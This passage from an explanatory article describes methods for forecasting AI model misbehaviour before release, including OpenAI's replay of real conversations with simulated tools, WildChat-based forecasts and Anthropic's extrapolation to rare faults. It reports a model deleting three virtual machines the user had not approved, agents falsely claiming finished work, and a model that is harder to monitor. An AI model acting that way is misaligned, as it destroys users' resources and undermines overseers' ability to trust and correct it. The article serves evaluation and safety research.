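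The standard tests were also easy to recognise. The judging model relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A test that looked more like ordinary work might be much harder to recognise, and OpenAI notes that many of its own tests use real conversations and don't have this problem. The comparison shows that replays avoid the obvious signs of a test, but not that replays are the only way to avoid them.

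### Simulating the tools in a replay

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A programming agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each reply depends on files and services that have changed since. Connecting the unreleased model to the real services could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a language model invent the tools' replies, as earlier tool simulators did, but gave it four kinds of help:

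- the record of what happened in the original task, including any tools that failed
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that need no outside connection
- a searchable collection of real tool replies from other tasks
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its programming agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 did the replay. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated continuations in random order and was asked to pick the real one. When the simulation ran without the extra help, this judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the error rate was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

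A result near 50% means that this judge couldn't tell the difference, but a better judge might. The result is also an average over whole tasks. The original record helps most when the new model acts much like the old one, and helps less when the new model departs from what the old one did. An agent doing something dangerous for the first time is one such departure, so the simulator may be least realistic in the most important cases.

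The team therefore also compared fault rates. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, the rates were close to the real ones and "just about" within the margin of error. This is better evidence for a risk forecast than the judge's confusion, because a simulation can look convincing and still produce the wrong outcomes. The simulated sales customers in TRACER did this before the second stage of their training.

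### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 from WildChat, which people had agreed to make public in exchange for free use of older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

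Outsiders also can't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misleading behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, although detecting some faults, such as hiding uncertainty, depends more on the reasoning.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five OpenAI models and reports a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. They are precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model will double how often a fault occurs.

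The forecasts were much worse for six faults typical of agents, such as falsely claiming to have completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misleading behaviour, since these six faults make up most of that group. It probably reflects a few extreme cases. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for these faults, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and people rarely used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected.

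They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of faults. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test of dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, this test and Petri ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may give some indication of how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday faults. If the second is right, the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge gave almost the same order.

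### One response, and yesterday's users

The simulation covers one response, which can be to any user message in a conversation, so some replays begin after many turns and include harm that builds up slowly. This may be one reason why Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. Another may be that their graders look for faults in a single response. Further turns could matter much more if the outcome were a relapse, which depends on what the user does next.

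When a replay starts late in a conversation, the old model has written all the earlier responses. A new model that tends to agree with users from the start could gradually make them more confident about stopping their tablets. The old model's conversations would contain few such users, so the replay would rarely test how the new model responds to them.

Users can change too. A model with better medical knowledge may attract people with more serious questions, and a new tool may lead to requests that nobody made before. Traffic changed only modestly between the GPT-5 models, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly.

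### Extrapolating to rare faults

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Even if a million replays showed no faults, by the $3/n$ rule the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 30 faults a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

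A method from Anthropic gets more information from each test. Where OpenAI generates one response to each conversation, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given prompt produces the fault, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A prompt that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single try, but it has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. A model that faces far more prompts after release will meet some with higher probabilities than any in the test. The method predicts how high they will go:

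1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt, either by generating many responses or by reading it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. There $S=1/n$, so the score is $Q(n)=-(\ln n+b)/a$. (The paper prints this step with the opposite sign for $b$, apparently by mistake.)
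5. Convert the score back into a probability, $p=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose the prompt at the top 1% of a test has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the one at the top 0.1% has 1%. The line through these two invented points implies that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in $n$:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
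| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

So a model that almost never fails in a test with 1,000 prompts could fail a quarter of the time on a prompt it gets in use. A straight line is a reasonable choice because, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a line. But the developer has to assume that the ten highest scores already show the pattern.

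The risk can also be high when no single prompt is dangerous. If a model answers each of $n$ prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the team used tests with 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to predict the probability for the most dangerous one among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 86% of the time. Over all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The table compares the method's average error with that of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

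| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecasts are usually within a factor of ten, so an average error of 50-fold probably means that some are wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities are so small that even large relative errors hardly matter in practice, and forecasts for the most dangerous request were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. For safety, it matters more that the line underestimated the danger in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

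For most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, they generated 100 to 500 responses to each request and checked them for a keyword that would indicate those instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% three times out of four.

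All of this assumes that users send the same kind of prompts after release as in the test. Attackers change their prompts as they learn from their failures, and extrapolation can't predict a method of attack that is missing from the test. The largest real comparison also covered only three orders of magnitude and fell far short of the billions of requests that a popular chatbot receives.

Williams and colleagues cite this work among possible ways to extend deployment simulation to rare faults. A developer could take the openings of real conversations about stopping a medicine and sample hundreds of replies to each, to find which openings are most likely to produce reply A. This takes a lot of computation, which Jones and colleagues suggest reducing by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

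### Use in later releases

OpenAI has published replay forecasts in several *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated the method as better established. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, although sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

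By then, OpenAI had changed how it makes these predictions. It replayed both models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the two simulated rates, instead of comparing a simulated rate with a real one. If the replay misses nine tenths of the cases of a fault with both models, the predicted change will still be right. This works only if the replay distorts both models' rates equally. A biased user simulator has to meet the same condition to rank two replies correctly.

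The replay seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misleading behaviour, though several errors for misleading behaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI also used a lenient 10% significance level to decide which changes were real. At that level, about two in every 20 comparisons would appear significant even if nothing had changed, and the card reports four significant changes.

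The July card omits the last of the five steps. OpenAI says it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much since April. At that point, GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which OpenAI had committed to forecasts without seeing the outcomes and then checked them publicly.

The closest thing to a later confirmation comes from a replay of agents' programming tasks inside OpenAI. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company found increases of a similar size. In one real case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. Some of the replayed tasks came from people who were already using an early version of Sol, which weakens the confirmation.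 The simulated tools were also less convincing than before, perhaps because Sol, which judged them, was a better judge. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But it also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the graders relied on the model's reasoning, as they did for earlier models, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour they missed.

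These results all come from the companies that developed the methods. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's method "held up", but based this on OpenAI's own figures. Outside researchers can use WildChat to forecast fault rates for any model they can access, but only the developer can measure the real rates needed to check those forecasts.
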